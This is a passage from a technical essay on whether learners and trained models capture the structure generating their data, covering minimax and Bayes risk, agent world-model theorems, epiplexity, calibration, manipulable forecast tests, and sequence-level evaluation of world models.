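Several replies from 2026 relax the assumptions. Cifuentes extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided that δ is below one half. This limit makes sense because an agent can achieve a δ of one half without knowing anything. A coin flip between two complementary bets wins half the time, which is always at least half the best possible chance. Cifuentes also shows that far fewer goals are enough, and extends the result to environments that the agent sees only in part. Goyal and Yadav's *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* covers partly hidden environments that can be restarted, so an observer can return the agent to roughly the same situation and question it again.

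Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, notes that when part of the state is hidden, different hidden dynamics can produce the same observable behaviour on every goal up to a given depth, much as the row and the ring produce the same records. An agent can therefore achieve low regret without telling these dynamics apart, but to do so it must remember differences between histories that matter for the predictions it is tested on.

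### The world is not an adversary

The minimax definition imagines that nature picks the structure on which a procedure does worst. Nobody thinks that physics or language works this way, so it may be more sensible to ask how well a procedure does on average. By this measure the best choice is the Bayes procedure for some prior π, whose average risk is

inf_A E_{S∼π} E_S[ℓ(A(D), S)].

Worst-case and average error can differ greatly. The minimax risk for deciding whether a coin is exactly fair is one half, no better than guessing, however many tosses there are. But suppose half of all coins are exactly fair and the others have chances of heads spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best procedure for this prior is wrong about 1.6% of the time with 10,000 tosses and about 0.2% of the time with a million.

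The usual reply is that the prior may be wrong. If every coin someone meets lands heads 51% of the time, they will wrongly conclude that the coin is fair about 83% of the time when using the same procedure with 10,000 tosses. The low average error depended on such coins being rare. One might learn the right proportions of coins from experience, but it is much harder to say what share of possible worlds has a given grammar or set of physical laws.

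Average performance can also force an agent to have a world model, so the argument from agents doesn't strictly need the worst case. Nayebi proves this with bets like those about the ten tries. Let u be the chance that one of the two bets succeeds, m = |u − 1/2| its distance from an even chance, and w the probability that the agent makes the worse bet. The regret, as a share of the best possible chance, is then

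w × 4m/(1 + 2m).

At r = 6 the better bet has a 65% chance, so m is 0.15 and the regret is 0.46w. If the regret is 0.02, the agent makes the worse bet at most about 4% of the time. On a nearly even bet, it could make the worse one half the time with the same regret. With more tries, a smaller share of the bets is nearly even, so a low average regret means that the agent usually makes the better bet on most of them.

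This gives a bound on the average error over all transitions. With an average regret of 0.02 and 10,000 tries, one version of the bound is about 0.05. Unlike the bound of Richens and colleagues, it doesn't shrink to zero as the goals get deeper, because a term proportional to the average regret remains. The worst-case condition is therefore still useful, since it lets deeper goals make up for a high regret.

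An experiment by Richens and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They trained agents on random behaviour in an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met a useful worst-case condition. A simplified version of their method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned deeper goals.

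The breadth of the tasks, more than the worst case itself, seems to force an agent to have a model. A single task forces very little modeling. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) assume a uniform prior over all environments with n states and m actions. They prove that learning which policy is optimal for one reward function gives exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment. With five states and two actions, that is 5 bits, while a full description of the environment takes 40 separate probabilities.

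Averages can be misleading when success depends on one step. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of web tasks, which often depend on logging in or submitting a form. An agent could predict almost every transition correctly and still fail all of these tasks because it is wrong about the login page. Someone who needs the agent to log in should care about that transition, however small its share of the average.

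### Does the choice of class decide the result?

A minimax guarantee shows little about what a procedure can learn from data if the class of structures is narrow. For example, if the class is all rows of 2 to 20 squares, a procedure can note how far the recorded walks reach and return a tracker for a row of that length. With enough walks, it will nearly always be right. But there are only 19 possible lengths, so the walks provide at most log₂ 19, or about 4.2 bits, of information about the structure. The designer of the procedure supplied everything else, including that the squares lie in a line and that every move covers one square, and so deserves most of the credit for discovering how the walker moves.

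Enlarging the class eventually makes success impossible, as with the class of all functions on 20-bit strings. Lu and colleagues argue that the goals in the agent theorem have this problem. They prove that if an agent is suboptimal and chooses its actions deterministically from the current state alone, no δ below 1 holds for goals of every depth. A result like this is plausible partly because shortfalls can multiply. An agent that reaches 90% of the best possible chance on each of 50 independent sub-goals reaches only about 0.5% of it on the whole sequence.

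The proof is less damaging than it may sound, because an agent that looks only at the current state can't remember which sub-goals it has completed. Richens and colleagues let agents use the whole history and fix a maximum depth. Still, it is hard to believe that any real agent meets their condition for all very deep goals in a complicated environment.

Lu and colleagues respond by certifying one transition at a time. They test the agent on goals whose best possible chance of success depends only on that transition. With P = 0.7, δ = 0.05 and n = 100, their bound on the error is about 0.017, compared with 0.067 for the bound from Richens and colleagues. An agent can then have a certificate for the login page even if it performs very badly elsewhere. One drawback is that the certifying algorithm takes the true transition probability as an input, so testers can use it to check an agent's knowledge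 of an environment they already understand, but not to learn how an unfamiliar one works.

None of this removes the dependence on the class, and I.I.D. samples can't remove it either, since they don't reveal which structures someone should have considered. A tester can, however, state the class and show what the guarantee excludes. The agent theorems offer a useful pattern. Goals about the next state alone are too narrow, because an agent can succeed at all of them without a model. Goals of unlimited depth are too broad for any imperfect agent of the kind that Lu and colleagues consider. Success at goals between these extremes is possible and informative. Nayebi also points out that theorems of this kind can't show that an agent tracks a difference if none of its goals depends on it.

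### When the samples are enough but the time is not

The infimum in the minimax formula ranges over all procedures, including those that would take longer than the age of the universe to run. Parity functions show how much this can matter. Without noise, learning one is easy, because each labelled example is a linear equation and a computer can solve thousands of them quickly. If the strings have 1,000 bits and each label is wrong with probability 10%, a few thousand examples are still almost certain to identify the function, but no known algorithm can find it in a practical amount of time.

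The samples still contain enough information to identify the true function. It disagrees with about 10% of the labels, while any other parity function disagrees with about half. The probability that a given wrong function fits k examples at least as well as the true one is at most 0.8ᵏ. There are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ wrong functions, so with 3,200 examples the probability that any of them fits that well is below 2¹⁰⁰⁰ × 0.8³²⁰⁰, or less than one in a billion. A procedure that picks the function with the fewest disagreements therefore has almost no risk, even in the worst case.

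But that procedure has to compare about 10³⁰¹ functions. The method for solving equations doesn't help, because it adds equations together and the errors accumulate. The sum of 20 noisy labels is correct only 50.6% of the time. Faster methods exist, but their running time still grows almost exponentially with the number of bits, and the security of some encryption schemes depends on there being no efficient method. A minimax guarantee can therefore be excellent even when no practical learner predicts better than chance.

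Defenders of the minimax definition can reply that the negative results still hold. If no procedure can tell the row from the ring, even with unlimited time, then a neural network can't either. The positive results need more caution, since a low minimax risk shows only that the samples contain the answer. One could restrict the infimum to procedures that finish within a given time, but it would then be much harder to prove what the best of them can do.

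### A simple generator that looks like noise

Time limits also affect what the best trained model looks like. A pseudorandom generator is a short program that stretches a random string, the seed, into a much longer string that no efficient test can distinguish from a truly random one. Suppose it turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits, with a new seed for each sample. A predictor with unlimited time could try every seed, and its total log loss would average only 256 bits per sample, compared with a million bits for a predictor that assigns each bit a probability of 1/2.

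Fortnow (2026), in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, proves that a feasible model can't do noticeably better than the coin flips, and that the best one must end up almost the same as them. Feasible here means that the model's size and running time grow only polynomially with the length of the string. The model must also give every string at least some minimal probability, as language models normally do. Let D be the generator's distribution, U the uniform distribution and μ the model. The proof compares how well μ and U predict the same string:

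1. Define f(x) = log₂(1/μ(x)) − n, where n is the length of the string x. This is the number of extra bits that μ loses on x compared with coin flips.
2. Averaged over strings from D, f is at most zero if the model does at least as well as coin flips on its training distribution.
3. Averaged over strings from U, f equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence of U from μ, which is never negative.
4. A computer can calculate f efficiently. If its two averages differed noticeably, f would be a test that distinguishes the generator from chance, which by definition doesn't exist.
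5. The average in step 3 is therefore almost zero, so μ is almost uniform.

The pseudorandom generator may be only a few lines of code, but the best feasible model of its output contains no trace of that code. Compared with a predictor that has unlimited computation, the model would appear to fail badly because its loss is almost a million bits higher, but no feasible model could avoid that extra loss. This result assumes that secure pseudorandom generators exist, as modern cryptography does.

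Sometimes a feasible model exists but training can't find it. Fortnow's example is a cipher with one fixed secret key. Each sample is an encrypted message followed by the original. A model with the key in its parameters could decrypt the first part and predict the second perfectly. A training procedure that found such a model from samples would have broken the cipher. So even a standard that compares a model only with other feasible models can require more than any feasible learner can achieve.

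### How much structure can a limited learner extract?

If unlimited predictors are the wrong comparison, we need another way to measure how much there was to learn. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure that depends on the learner's computing budget. They consider every program P that can sample from a distribution and calculate probabilities under it within a time limit T. Among these, they take the program P* that minimises

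|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where X is the whole dataset and |P| is the length of the program in bits. This is the two-part description that Freeborn uses, with a time limit added. The length of P* is the epiplexity of the data, short for epistemic complexity, and the second term is the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random.

For 1,000 recorded walks on the five-square row, the best program is roughly the position tracker. The epiplexity is the length of the tracker's short counting rule, and the time-bounded entropy is about 75,000 bits. Finzi and colleagues prove that for a pseudorandom generator's output, the epiplexity is almost constant and the time-bounded entropy is nearly the maximum, which agrees with Fortnow's result.

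Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks and estimate how much information training puts into them. They have two methods:

- **The loss curve.** The estimate is the area between the loss during training and the final loss. If the loss falls in a straight line from 1 bit to 0.75 bits per move over 10,000 moves and then stays there, the area is 1,250 bits. Random data gives almost no area because the loss never falls, and very simple data gives little because it falls at once.
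- **Teacher and student.** One network, the teacher, trains on the real data, and another, the student, trains on samples that the teacher generates. At each step, the cost of describing the student's next sample is about the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two networks. The estimate is the sum of these costs.

Both methods also use the network size and the amount of training that give the shortest total description within the budget. The first method is easy to use because developers have a loss curve from every training run, but its estimate isn't rigorous. It subtracts one upper bound from another, so the result isn't necessarily a bound on anything. The second method gives an actual description of the network with a known running time, but it is typically 2 to 10 times slower. The first estimate is usually several times larger than the second, though the two mostly rank similar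 datasets in the same order.

Cellular automata show what the measure captures. These are rows of cells, each 0 or 1, that change step by step according to a rule about each cell and its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, so 8 bits are enough to name one. Finzi and colleagues trained networks to predict the state of 64 cells after 48 steps:

| Rule | Loss during training | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
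|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Falls quickly, then levels off | Low | Low |
| 30 | Doesn't fall | Low | High |
| 54 | Keeps falling slowly | High | Medium |

The three generating rules are equally short, but only rule 54 gave the network much to learn. Its patterns contain shapes that travel and collide, and a network without enough compute to simulate every step can improve its predictions by learning how these shapes behave.

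Structure of this kind is different from the structure that generated the data. In a further experiment with rule 54, Finzi and colleagues let some networks work through the intermediate steps. Above a certain computing budget, these networks suddenly gave the shorter description, probably because they had learned to apply the simple rule repeatedly, and the measured epiplexity dropped sharply. Epiplexity was therefore higher while the learner relied on a collection of regularities than after it had probably found the rule. Finzi and colleagues expect such reversals to be uncommon in natural data, but a high epiplexity doesn't show that a model has found what produced its data.

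A predictor may also need abilities that the generator lacks. The author of a murder mystery can choose the culprit first, but a reader has to work out who it was. Finzi and colleagues tested a simple version in which a table of probabilities generates a long sequence made up of eight different symbols. They showed the networks only part of the table, so the networks had to infer the rest from the sequence. The networks learned both to use the visible part and to estimate the hidden part, although the program that generated the data never had to estimate anything. The epiplexity was higher than when the networks saw all of the table or none of it.

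What a network learns can also depend on the order of the data. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on chess games with the final board placed either after the moves or before them. Working out the moves from the final board is harder than working out the board from the moves. With enough compute, the board-first data had a higher loss and a higher epiplexity. After further training, the board-first networks solved chess puzzles about as well as the moves-first networks and were clearly better at judging which side was ahead. Comparing losses alone would have favoured the moves-first networks, even though they were worse at judging positions.

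In the natural data that Finzi and colleagues measured, text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess games and then small images. More than 99% of the information in the images looked random. They suggest that text's high epiplexity helps explain why training on it transfers so widely. They also stress that epiplexity measures only how much structure a model extracts, and doesn't guarantee that any of it will be useful for a particular task.

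## Can a test tell a model that knows the structure from one that does not?

Someone who receives a finished model may have to judge it by its forecasts alone. Economists and statisticians have studied this problem for human experts since the 1990s. A forecaster claims to know the probabilities behind a sequence of events, such as whether it rains each day. A tester who doesn't know these probabilities tries to find out whether the claim is true by comparing the forecasts with what happens.

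In this literature, a law is a probability distribution over whole sequences of outcomes. It gives a probability for the next outcome after every possible history, as a next-step predictor does. A test is a rule, fixed in advance, for accepting or rejecting the forecaster. Whatever the real law is, a forecaster who announces it should pass a useful test with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε might be 5%. Without this requirement, a test could reject everyone and so catch every forecaster who doesn't know the law.

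These tests can't distinguish between structures that produce the same probability distribution over the data. The five-square row and the ring of eight squares produce the same distribution over the recorded moves, so even a perfect test would accept a forecaster who believed in the wrong structure.

### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which they forecast 70%, on about 20% of the days for which they forecast 20%, and so on. Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, measures the error over T days as

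K = Σ (n(d)/T) × |ā(d) − d|,

where the sum is over the forecasts d, n(d) is the number of days with that forecast, and ā(d) is the share of those days on which it rained. Suppose a forecaster says 80% on five days, of which three are rainy, and 20% on five others, of which one is rainy. The first group is off by 20 percentage points and the second is exactly right, so K is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.1.

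Calibration is easy to achieve with uninformative forecasts. Foster and Hart (2023) give the example of a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster alternates correctly between 100% and 0%, while another always says 50%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but they have different refinement scores. The refinement score is the average of ā(1 − ā) over all days, where ā is the share of rainy days among days with the same forecast. It is 0 for the first forecaster and 0.25 for the second. A lower score is better because it means the forecasts sort the days into groups with similar outcomes.

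The models of the five-square row show the same thing over a long walk:

| | Calibration error | Refinement score |
|---|---|---|
| Position tracker | 0 | 0.188 |
| Three-move model | 0 | 0.228 |
| Always 1/2 | 0 | 0.250 |

The three-move model is calibrated by construction because each forecast is how often R follows a given triple. Its refinement score is worse than the tracker's, but testers can see this only if they know what score is attainable. Foster and Vohra (2011) note in *Calibration* that tests based on log loss have the same limitation.

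A tester can also check calibration on chosen subsets of the data. When the walker is on square 5, the three-move model gives R an average probability of about 32%, but R never occurs there. This check reveals the model's error immediately, but only a tester who already knows where the row ends would think of it.

### How to be calibrated without knowing anything

*Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) proved that a forecaster with no knowledge of the weather can be calibrated on every possible sequence of rainy and dry days. According to Hart, several journals rejected the paper on the grounds that the result "cannot be true".

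The forecaster has to randomise, because if the forecasts were predictable, Nature could make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keep it dry otherwise. Every forecast would then be off by at least 50 points. Nature can know the forecaster's method and all past forecasts, but not today's random choice.

Pomatto, in *Calibration and Approachability*, presents a simple version with only two forecasts, 25% and 75%. The standard is loose. It should rain on at most half of the 25% days and at least half of the 75% days. The forecaster keeps two counts:

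- The surplus, e, is the number of rainy days among the 25% days, minus half the number of 25% days.
- The shortfall, d, is half the number of 75% days, minus the number of rainy days among them.

If there is no shortfall, the forecaster says 75%. If there is a shortfall but no surplus, the forecaster says 25%. If both are positive, the forecaster says 25% with probability d/(d + e) and 75% otherwise.

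Suppose e is 4 and d is 6, so the forecaster says 25% with probability 0.6. If it rains, a forecast of 25% raises e by 1/2 and a forecast of 75% lowers d by 1/2. The expected change in e² + d² is therefore 2 × 4 × 0.3 − 2 × 6 × 0.2 + 1/4 = 1/4. If it stays dry, the first two terms change sign and still cancel, leaving 1/4 again. Counting only positive values of e and d, the expected sum of squares is at most T/4 after T days, whatever the weather. After 10,000 days, e and d are typically no more than about 50 days each, or 0.5% of the total. The forecaster achieves this only by correcting its past errors, without learning anything about weather.

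Hart proves that some random forecasting strategy guarantees an expected calibration error of at most 1/N after N³ days. The guarantee holds after 1,000 days for an error of 10 percentage points and after a million days for an error of 1 point.

Adding more subsets to the test doesn't solve the problem. Foster and Vohra describe a later result in which a forecaster passes every calibration check on a countable list, even a list of all the checks that a computer program could run. But this guarantees only that the forecasts will eventually match past frequencies, not that they will be close to the true probabilities of future events.

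### Why better tests don't help

*The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* (Sandroni, 2003) showed that the problem isn't specific to calibration. Any test that reaches a verdict in finite time and rarely rejects the truth is manipulable, meaning that someone who doesn't know the law behind the data can pass it whatever the data turn out to be.

A single draw from an urn shows why this might be true. *Redeeming Falsifiability?* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2025) uses an example from earlier work in which a forecaster must name a colour that won't be drawn. Suppose there are 20 possible colours. If they are equally common, even an expert who knows this will be wrong 5% of the time, so a test that is fair to the expert must tolerate a 5% risk of failure. But someone who knows nothing about the mix of colours can name one of the 20 at random and will also be wrong 5% of the time, whichever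 colour is drawn.

The general proof treats testing as a zero-sum game between Nature and the forecaster:

1. Nature chooses a sequence of outcomes, and the forecaster chooses a law to announce. The forecaster wins if the test accepts that law on that sequence. Both sides may randomise.
2. Suppose Nature has to reveal its random strategy first. It might pick a coin that lands heads 30% of the time or one that lands heads 70% of the time, with equal probability. This mixture of two laws is itself a law. It gives heads a probability of 50% on the first toss, 58% after one head, and so on.
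3. The forecaster announces that law. It is the true law of the data, so the test accepts it with probability at least 1 − ε.
4. The forecaster therefore has a good reply to every strategy of Nature's. By the minimax theorem, one random strategy does almost equally well against all of them, and so passes with probability close to 1 − ε on every sequence.

Step 3 needs a rich class of laws, because the test must be guaranteed to accept every mixture of the laws that Nature might use, as well as each law itself. Step 4 relies on the finite horizon because the minimax theorem can fail in infinite games. The forecaster has infinitely many laws to choose from even when the test is finite, so Sandroni uses Ky Fan's extension of the theorem. This extension requires the chance of passing to vary in a sufficiently regular way, which a verdict in finite time ensures.

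Other proofs weaken the finite-time condition. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) lets the tester wait forever before accepting, as long as any rejection comes in finite time and depends only on the data and forecasts so far. In the same year, Shmaya proved that essentially every test based only on actual outcomes and the forecasts made along the way can be manipulated.

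A test that looks demanding can be very easy to manipulate. *Testable forecasts* (Pomatto, 2021) considers a tester who fixes a benchmark probability distribution and accepts a forecaster only if the observed sequence is more probable under the forecaster's distribution than under the benchmark. Ten days of rainy or dry weather have 1,024 possible sequences. An uninformed forecaster who knows the benchmark can pick one of these at random, declare it impossible, and scale up the benchmark's probabilities for the others. Every other sequence is then more probable than under the benchmark, so the forecaster passes at least 1,023 times out of 1,024.

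Keeping the test secret only partly helps. If the tester draws a test at random and the forecaster knows the odds, the proof that a forecaster can pass without knowing the structure still holds. But Olszewski and Sandroni also show that no single random strategy works against all such tests, so the forecaster has to know something about how the tester will choose.

### Restricting the possible laws

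The tester can block the proof by ruling out some laws in advance, so that a mixture of permitted laws isn't itself permitted. Suppose the tester knows that the data are independent tosses of one coin, and the forecaster must announce the coin's probability of heads. A random choice between a 30% coin and a 70% coin doesn't behave like any single coin, because early tosses carry information about later ones. The forecaster can't announce the mixture, so step 3 fails.

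Pomatto gives a test for such cases. The tester compares the forecaster's law with a mixture of all the permitted laws, and accepts the forecaster if the data are more probable under the forecaster's law. Suppose the data are 10,000 tosses of a coin, and the mixture gives equal weight to every possible bias. Every number of heads from 0 to 10,000 is then equally likely under the mixture, and whichever bias the forecaster announces, the test accepts them for at most about 3% of these numbers. So for any way an uninformed forecaster randomises, there is some true bias for which they pass at most about 3% of the time. An expert who correctly announces that the coin lands heads 70% of the time passes about 99.7% of the time.

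Pomatto proves that a test of this kind exists if and only if some mixture of the permitted laws is almost as far as possible, in total variation distance, from each of those laws. Independent tosses meet this condition, as do Markov processes, in which the next outcome depends only on the current one. The set of all laws within a fixed Kullback–Leibler divergence of some baseline does not, which matters because economists often describe uncertainty about a model this way.

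The number of sufficiently different laws limits how well the test can work. If the tester knows only that the data come from a row of 2 to 20 squares, an uninformed forecaster can guess the length and be right one time in 19, no matter how much data the tester collects.

*A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) shows that giving up the finite horizon can have a similar effect. It constructs a non-manipulable test for laws under which the order of outcomes doesn't matter. These include mixtures of coins, so step 3 still holds. But a forecaster's failure may not show in any finite amount of data.

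A tester with i.i.d. samples is in a much better position than one who faces an arbitrary sequence. Olszewski and Sandroni note that a tester who knows that outcomes are i.i.d. can learn their distribution from the data without an expert. This works well for coins but not directly for walks of 100 moves, because almost no walk will occur twice. We can measure a model's average loss on fresh walks, but that doesn't show how much lower the loss could have been.

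### Comparing two forecasters

A tester may not need to know the lowest possible loss if a better forecaster is available for comparison. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative testing of experts*, prove that a simple test can identify which of two forecasters knows the probability law that generates the data. The test uses only the forecasts they actually make, and for any desired precision, a fixed, finite amount of data is enough.

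The impossibility proof fails here because the informed rival knows which law Nature has drawn. If Nature picks the 70% coin, the rival announces 70% from the first toss, while an uninformed forecaster who announces the mixture starts at 50%. The uninformed forecaster soon learns which coin it is, and their forecasts then differ little. *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing* (Stewart, 2009) points out that an uninformed forecaster can pass this kind of comparison only by making forecasts close to the informed one's.

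This is a good reason to compare trained models' losses on the same data. The tracker's advantage of 0.18 bits per move adds up to about 18 bits over a 100-move walk, so a typical walk of that length is more than 200,000 times as probable under the tracker as under the three-move model. A tester who has both models can see that the tracker is better without knowing anything about the row.

Winning a comparison doesn't show that a forecaster knows the law. Foster and Vohra report that if none of the forecasters knows the law, each can still pass a test that tries to certify forecasters as well as rank them, by forecasting strategically. The three-move model would easily beat a coin flip, and a tester who had only those two might conclude that the model knows the law.

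Comparing candidates is harder when they make decisions instead of forecasts. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) considers a decision-maker and an adviser who recommends alternatives. The tester observes only the consequences of the decisions actually taken. A test that averages a score over time can identify the better informed of the two if they choose simultaneously, but no such test works in general if one responds to the other. Even a successful test can distort behaviour. With two options, a decision-maker trying to pass may achieve no more than half the benefit of the best decisions, and choosing at random would also achieve half.

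### Letting some experts fail

The impossibility proof assumes that an expert passes the test no matter what the law is. Stewart argues that this is an extreme demand, and considers a tester who has a prior over the possible laws and accepts that some experts will fail, as long as such cases are unlikely under the prior.

The tester makes forecasts by updating this prior as the data come in. The expert must satisfy two conditions:

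- In the long run, the observed data are more probable under the expert's forecasts than under the tester's.
- The sum of the squared differences between their forecasts grows without limit.

Without the second condition, an uninformed forecaster could pass by deviating from the tester's forecasts until a lucky guess put them ahead, and then copying the tester forever. Stewart proves that with both conditions in place, an uninformed forecaster passes with probability zero under the tester's prior, even if they know the prior.

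A true expert fails only if the tester's own forecasts approach the truth very quickly. Suppose the tester has a uniform prior over coins. After t tosses, the squared error of the tester's forecast is roughly proportional to 1/t. The sum of these errors grows without limit, so the expert passes. If the tester instead has a short list of possible rows, the tester soon learns from the data which one is right and no longer needs the expert, who then fails the test.

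The guarantee depends on the prior, much like the average-case guarantees for learning procedures, so it provides little assurance about laws to which the tester gives almost no weight. Stewart shows that the set of laws on which experts may fail is topologically small, but this doesn't mean such laws are rare in practice.

### Asking about data that never occurred

A weather forecaster who announces one probability a day never has to say what they would have forecast if the weather had been different. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, show that a tester who asks for the whole law in advance, including forecasts for histories that never occur, can use a nonmanipulable test. This holds even if every law is possible.

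In a simple version from Pomatto's lecture slides, each outcome is a white or a black swan. For any law, the probability that the first n swans are white and a black one appears later shrinks to zero as n grows. The tester finds the smallest n for which this probability is below 5% under the announced law, and rejects the law if that event happens. The test therefore rejects the true law less than 5% of the time.

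Suppose an uninformed forecaster picks a law at random. Each law has its own n, so some number N is at least as large as the n of almost any law they might pick. If the data consist of N white swans followed by a black one, the forecaster will almost certainly fail. Every random strategy fails on some sequences of this kind.

The test needs forecasts for events that didn't happen. Take two laws that both give each swan a 90% chance of being white. This chance never changes under the first law, but under the second, if the first 40 swans are all white, every later swan is certain to be white. The value of n is 29 for the first law and 26 for the second. If the data are 27 white swans followed by a black one, the test accepts the first law and rejects the second, even though both gave the same forecasts for all 28 swans.

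The theorem establishes that an uninformed forecaster can fail such a test, but Olszewski and Sandroni say that failure isn't necessarily likely. For any finite list of laws, the forecaster can make rejection unlikely under all of them. A test restricted to observed forecasts can't ensure that failure is even possible.

Unlike a weather forecaster, a trained model is a fixed function that returns a forecast for any record, including records that no walker has produced, and a tester can run it as often as they like. Millions of recorded walks would probably show no difference between a tracker for a row of 60 squares and one for an endless row. But a tester can give each model a record of 59 Rs and compare their next forecasts. The tracker for the 60-square row gives R a probability of zero, while the tracker for the endless row gives it a half.

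Queries have limits too:

- They show what the model predicts, not what is true. To grade the answers, the tester must know the structure, or at least some of its consequences. This is possible for board games and street maps, and practical tests on whole sequences make use of it.
- No one can check every record of 100 moves. If a model answers 300 randomly chosen queries correctly, the tester can be about 95% confident that its error rate is below 1%, but only for queries drawn in the same way.
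- Some records, such as RRRRR on the five-square row, have no right answer.
- Queries about the next move can't distinguish a model of the row from a model of the ring.

### Forecasts that no test in a class can fault

We can specify a class of tests and ask for a model that passes them all, instead of looking for a perfect test. Dwork and colleagues introduced this idea in 2021 as outcome indistinguishability. *Defensive Generation* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) extends it to a wide range of outcomes, including words, and to data that arrive one at a time and need not follow any law.

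At each step t, the learner sees some information xₜ, such as the history so far, and produces a probability distribution for the next outcome. Then the real outcome yₜ arrives. A test, f, assigns a number to the information, the outcome and a summary pₜ of the forecast. The gap for that test after T steps is

|Σ E[f(xₜ, pₜ, yₜ)] − Σ E[f(xₜ, pₜ, ỹₜ)]|,

where ỹₜ is an outcome drawn from the learner's own forecast, and the averages are over random choices by the learner. The forecasts are outcome indistinguishable if, for every test in the class, the gap grows more slowly than T. The average difference between real and simulated outcomes then shrinks to zero.

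In the walker example, whether tests can tell the model's moves from real ones depends on the class of tests allowed. One test gives 1 if the last three moves were RRR and the next is R, and 0 otherwise. On a long walk, its average is 1/64 both for real moves and for moves drawn from the three-move model. Every test that uses only the last three moves and the next one also has the same average for both. Another test gives 1 if the walker is on square 5 and the next move is R, and 0 otherwise. Its average is 0 for real moves and about 0.04 for the model's, so the gap between the two totals grows by about 0.04 with every move.

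Farina and Perdomo's algorithm, Defensive Generation, keeps the gap below a constant times √T. This is the best possible rate, because chance alone would produce a gap of about √T even if the outcomes were drawn from the learner's forecasts. In one application, the learner predicts the next token, and the tests are linear functions of a numerical summary of the text so far. If the summary and the test both have size 1, the average gap is at most 0.04 after 10,000 steps and 0.004 after a million.

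The method resembles the rule for forecasting 25% or 75%, but the algorithm keeps a running record of its errors in many dimensions instead of two. At each step, it finds a random forecast whose expected error won't add to the accumulated error in the same direction, whatever the outcome. The squared length of the error record then grows by at most a constant per step, so after T steps its length is at most proportional to √T. Randomising also makes the computation easier, because finding a single forecast with this property can be intractable, while recent algorithms can quickly find a suitable random choice among several. Farina and Perdomo say theirs is the first efficient method that works for infinite classes of tests when outcomes aren't limited to yes or no.

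One of their examples has a hidden structure. A state z changes over time, and the learner sees only an observation y:

zₜ₊₁ = A zₜ + noise, yₜ = C zₜ + noise.

The algorithm produces forecasts whose means and covariances pass every test that is linear in a fixed number of past observations, even if the hidden state has infinitely many dimensions. But Farina and Perdomo point out that the procedure "does not recover the matrices (A, C)", which determine how the state changes and what the observer sees of it.

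They motivate the approach with the idea that if no computation can distinguish a model's output from the real data, the model is effectively the real process. That may be reasonable for someone who needs only the forecasts, but the example shows that passing infinitely many tests isn't enough to establish that a model has learned A and C. The choice of tests matters here just as the choice of structures matters for a minimax guarantee.

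### Is a neural network like a strategic forecaster?

The forecaster in the impossibility proof is designed around the test and randomises its forecasts to pass it. An ordinary network is trained to predict samples, usually before anyone has chosen the test. So although the theorem shows that passing a manipulable test can't prove that a model knows the law, it doesn't show that a network that passes is probably ignorant of it.

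Many of the strategies also rely on correcting errors as outcomes arrive. A fixed network can respond to earlier moves within a walk, but it learns nothing from one test walk that it can use on the next. A strategy that exists mathematically may also be impossible to carry out in practice. Foster and Vohra describe a quick test on sequences that encode a large number followed by its factors. To pass it without knowing the law, a forecaster would have to factor such numbers, and nobody knows how to do that efficiently on an ordinary computer.

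The analogy is closer if developers know the test and repeatedly keep whichever model scores best. This selection can favour whatever raises the score, even if no model is trying to pass. A tester can reduce this risk by choosing new queries after the developers have finalised the model.

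## What do tests on whole sequences show?

A tester who knows the rules of a domain can grade a model's answer to any query, even one about a sequence that nobody has recorded. The simplest test gives the model the beginnings of many sequences and counts how often its most probable next step is legal. The three-move model gets a perfect score on this test even though it keeps no record of the walker's position. Testers can detect such a model by checking longer stretches of its output.

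### Why legal next steps prove so little

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a simplified Connect Four as an example. Two players take turns dropping disks into seven columns that hold 1,000 disks each, and the only rule is that nobody may play in a full column. A model that gives every column a probability of 1/7 at every turn has no information about the board, but more than 99% of its moves are legal because columns fill up only late in the game.

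Vafa and colleagues also prove that a model has the rules exactly right if, after every legal sequence, it allows all the legal next steps and no others. Checking next steps would therefore be enough if the check could cover every legal sequence. But a model that is right about 99% of next steps can still confuse most positions with each other, because many positions allow the same next steps and differ only in what they allow later.

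The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the late 1950s, gives a way to tell such positions apart in a domain with finitely many states. If we count states with identical futures as one state, two sequences lead to the same state exactly when the same continuations are possible after both. On the five-square row, R and RRL both leave the walker on square 2, so the same continuations are possible after both. RR leaves the walker on square 3. Squares 2 and 3 both allow a step in either direction, so no single move distinguishes them. The sequence LL does, because it is possible from square 3 but not from square 2, where the first L brings the walker to the end of the row.

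Vafa and colleagues turn this into two measures:

- **Compression:** after two sequences that lead to the same state, the model should accept the same continuations.
- **Distinction:** after two sequences that lead to different states, the model should accept the continuations that are possible in one state and reject them in the other.

A model gives almost every continuation some probability, so the tester has to decide what counts as accepting one. Vafa and colleagues count a continuation as accepted if the model gives each step a probability above a threshold, ε, usually 1%.

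The three-move model fails the distinction test at any threshold. The records RLR and RRLR end on squares 2 and 3, but their last three moves are the same, so all the model's later forecasts are the same too. Its compression result depends on the threshold. RRRR and RRRRLR both end on square 5, where R is impossible, but the model's forecasts for R are 1/4 and 1/3. With a threshold of 1%, it passes because it accepts R after both records. With a threshold of 30%, it fails because it accepts R only after RRRRLR.

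### Taxi routes through Manhattan

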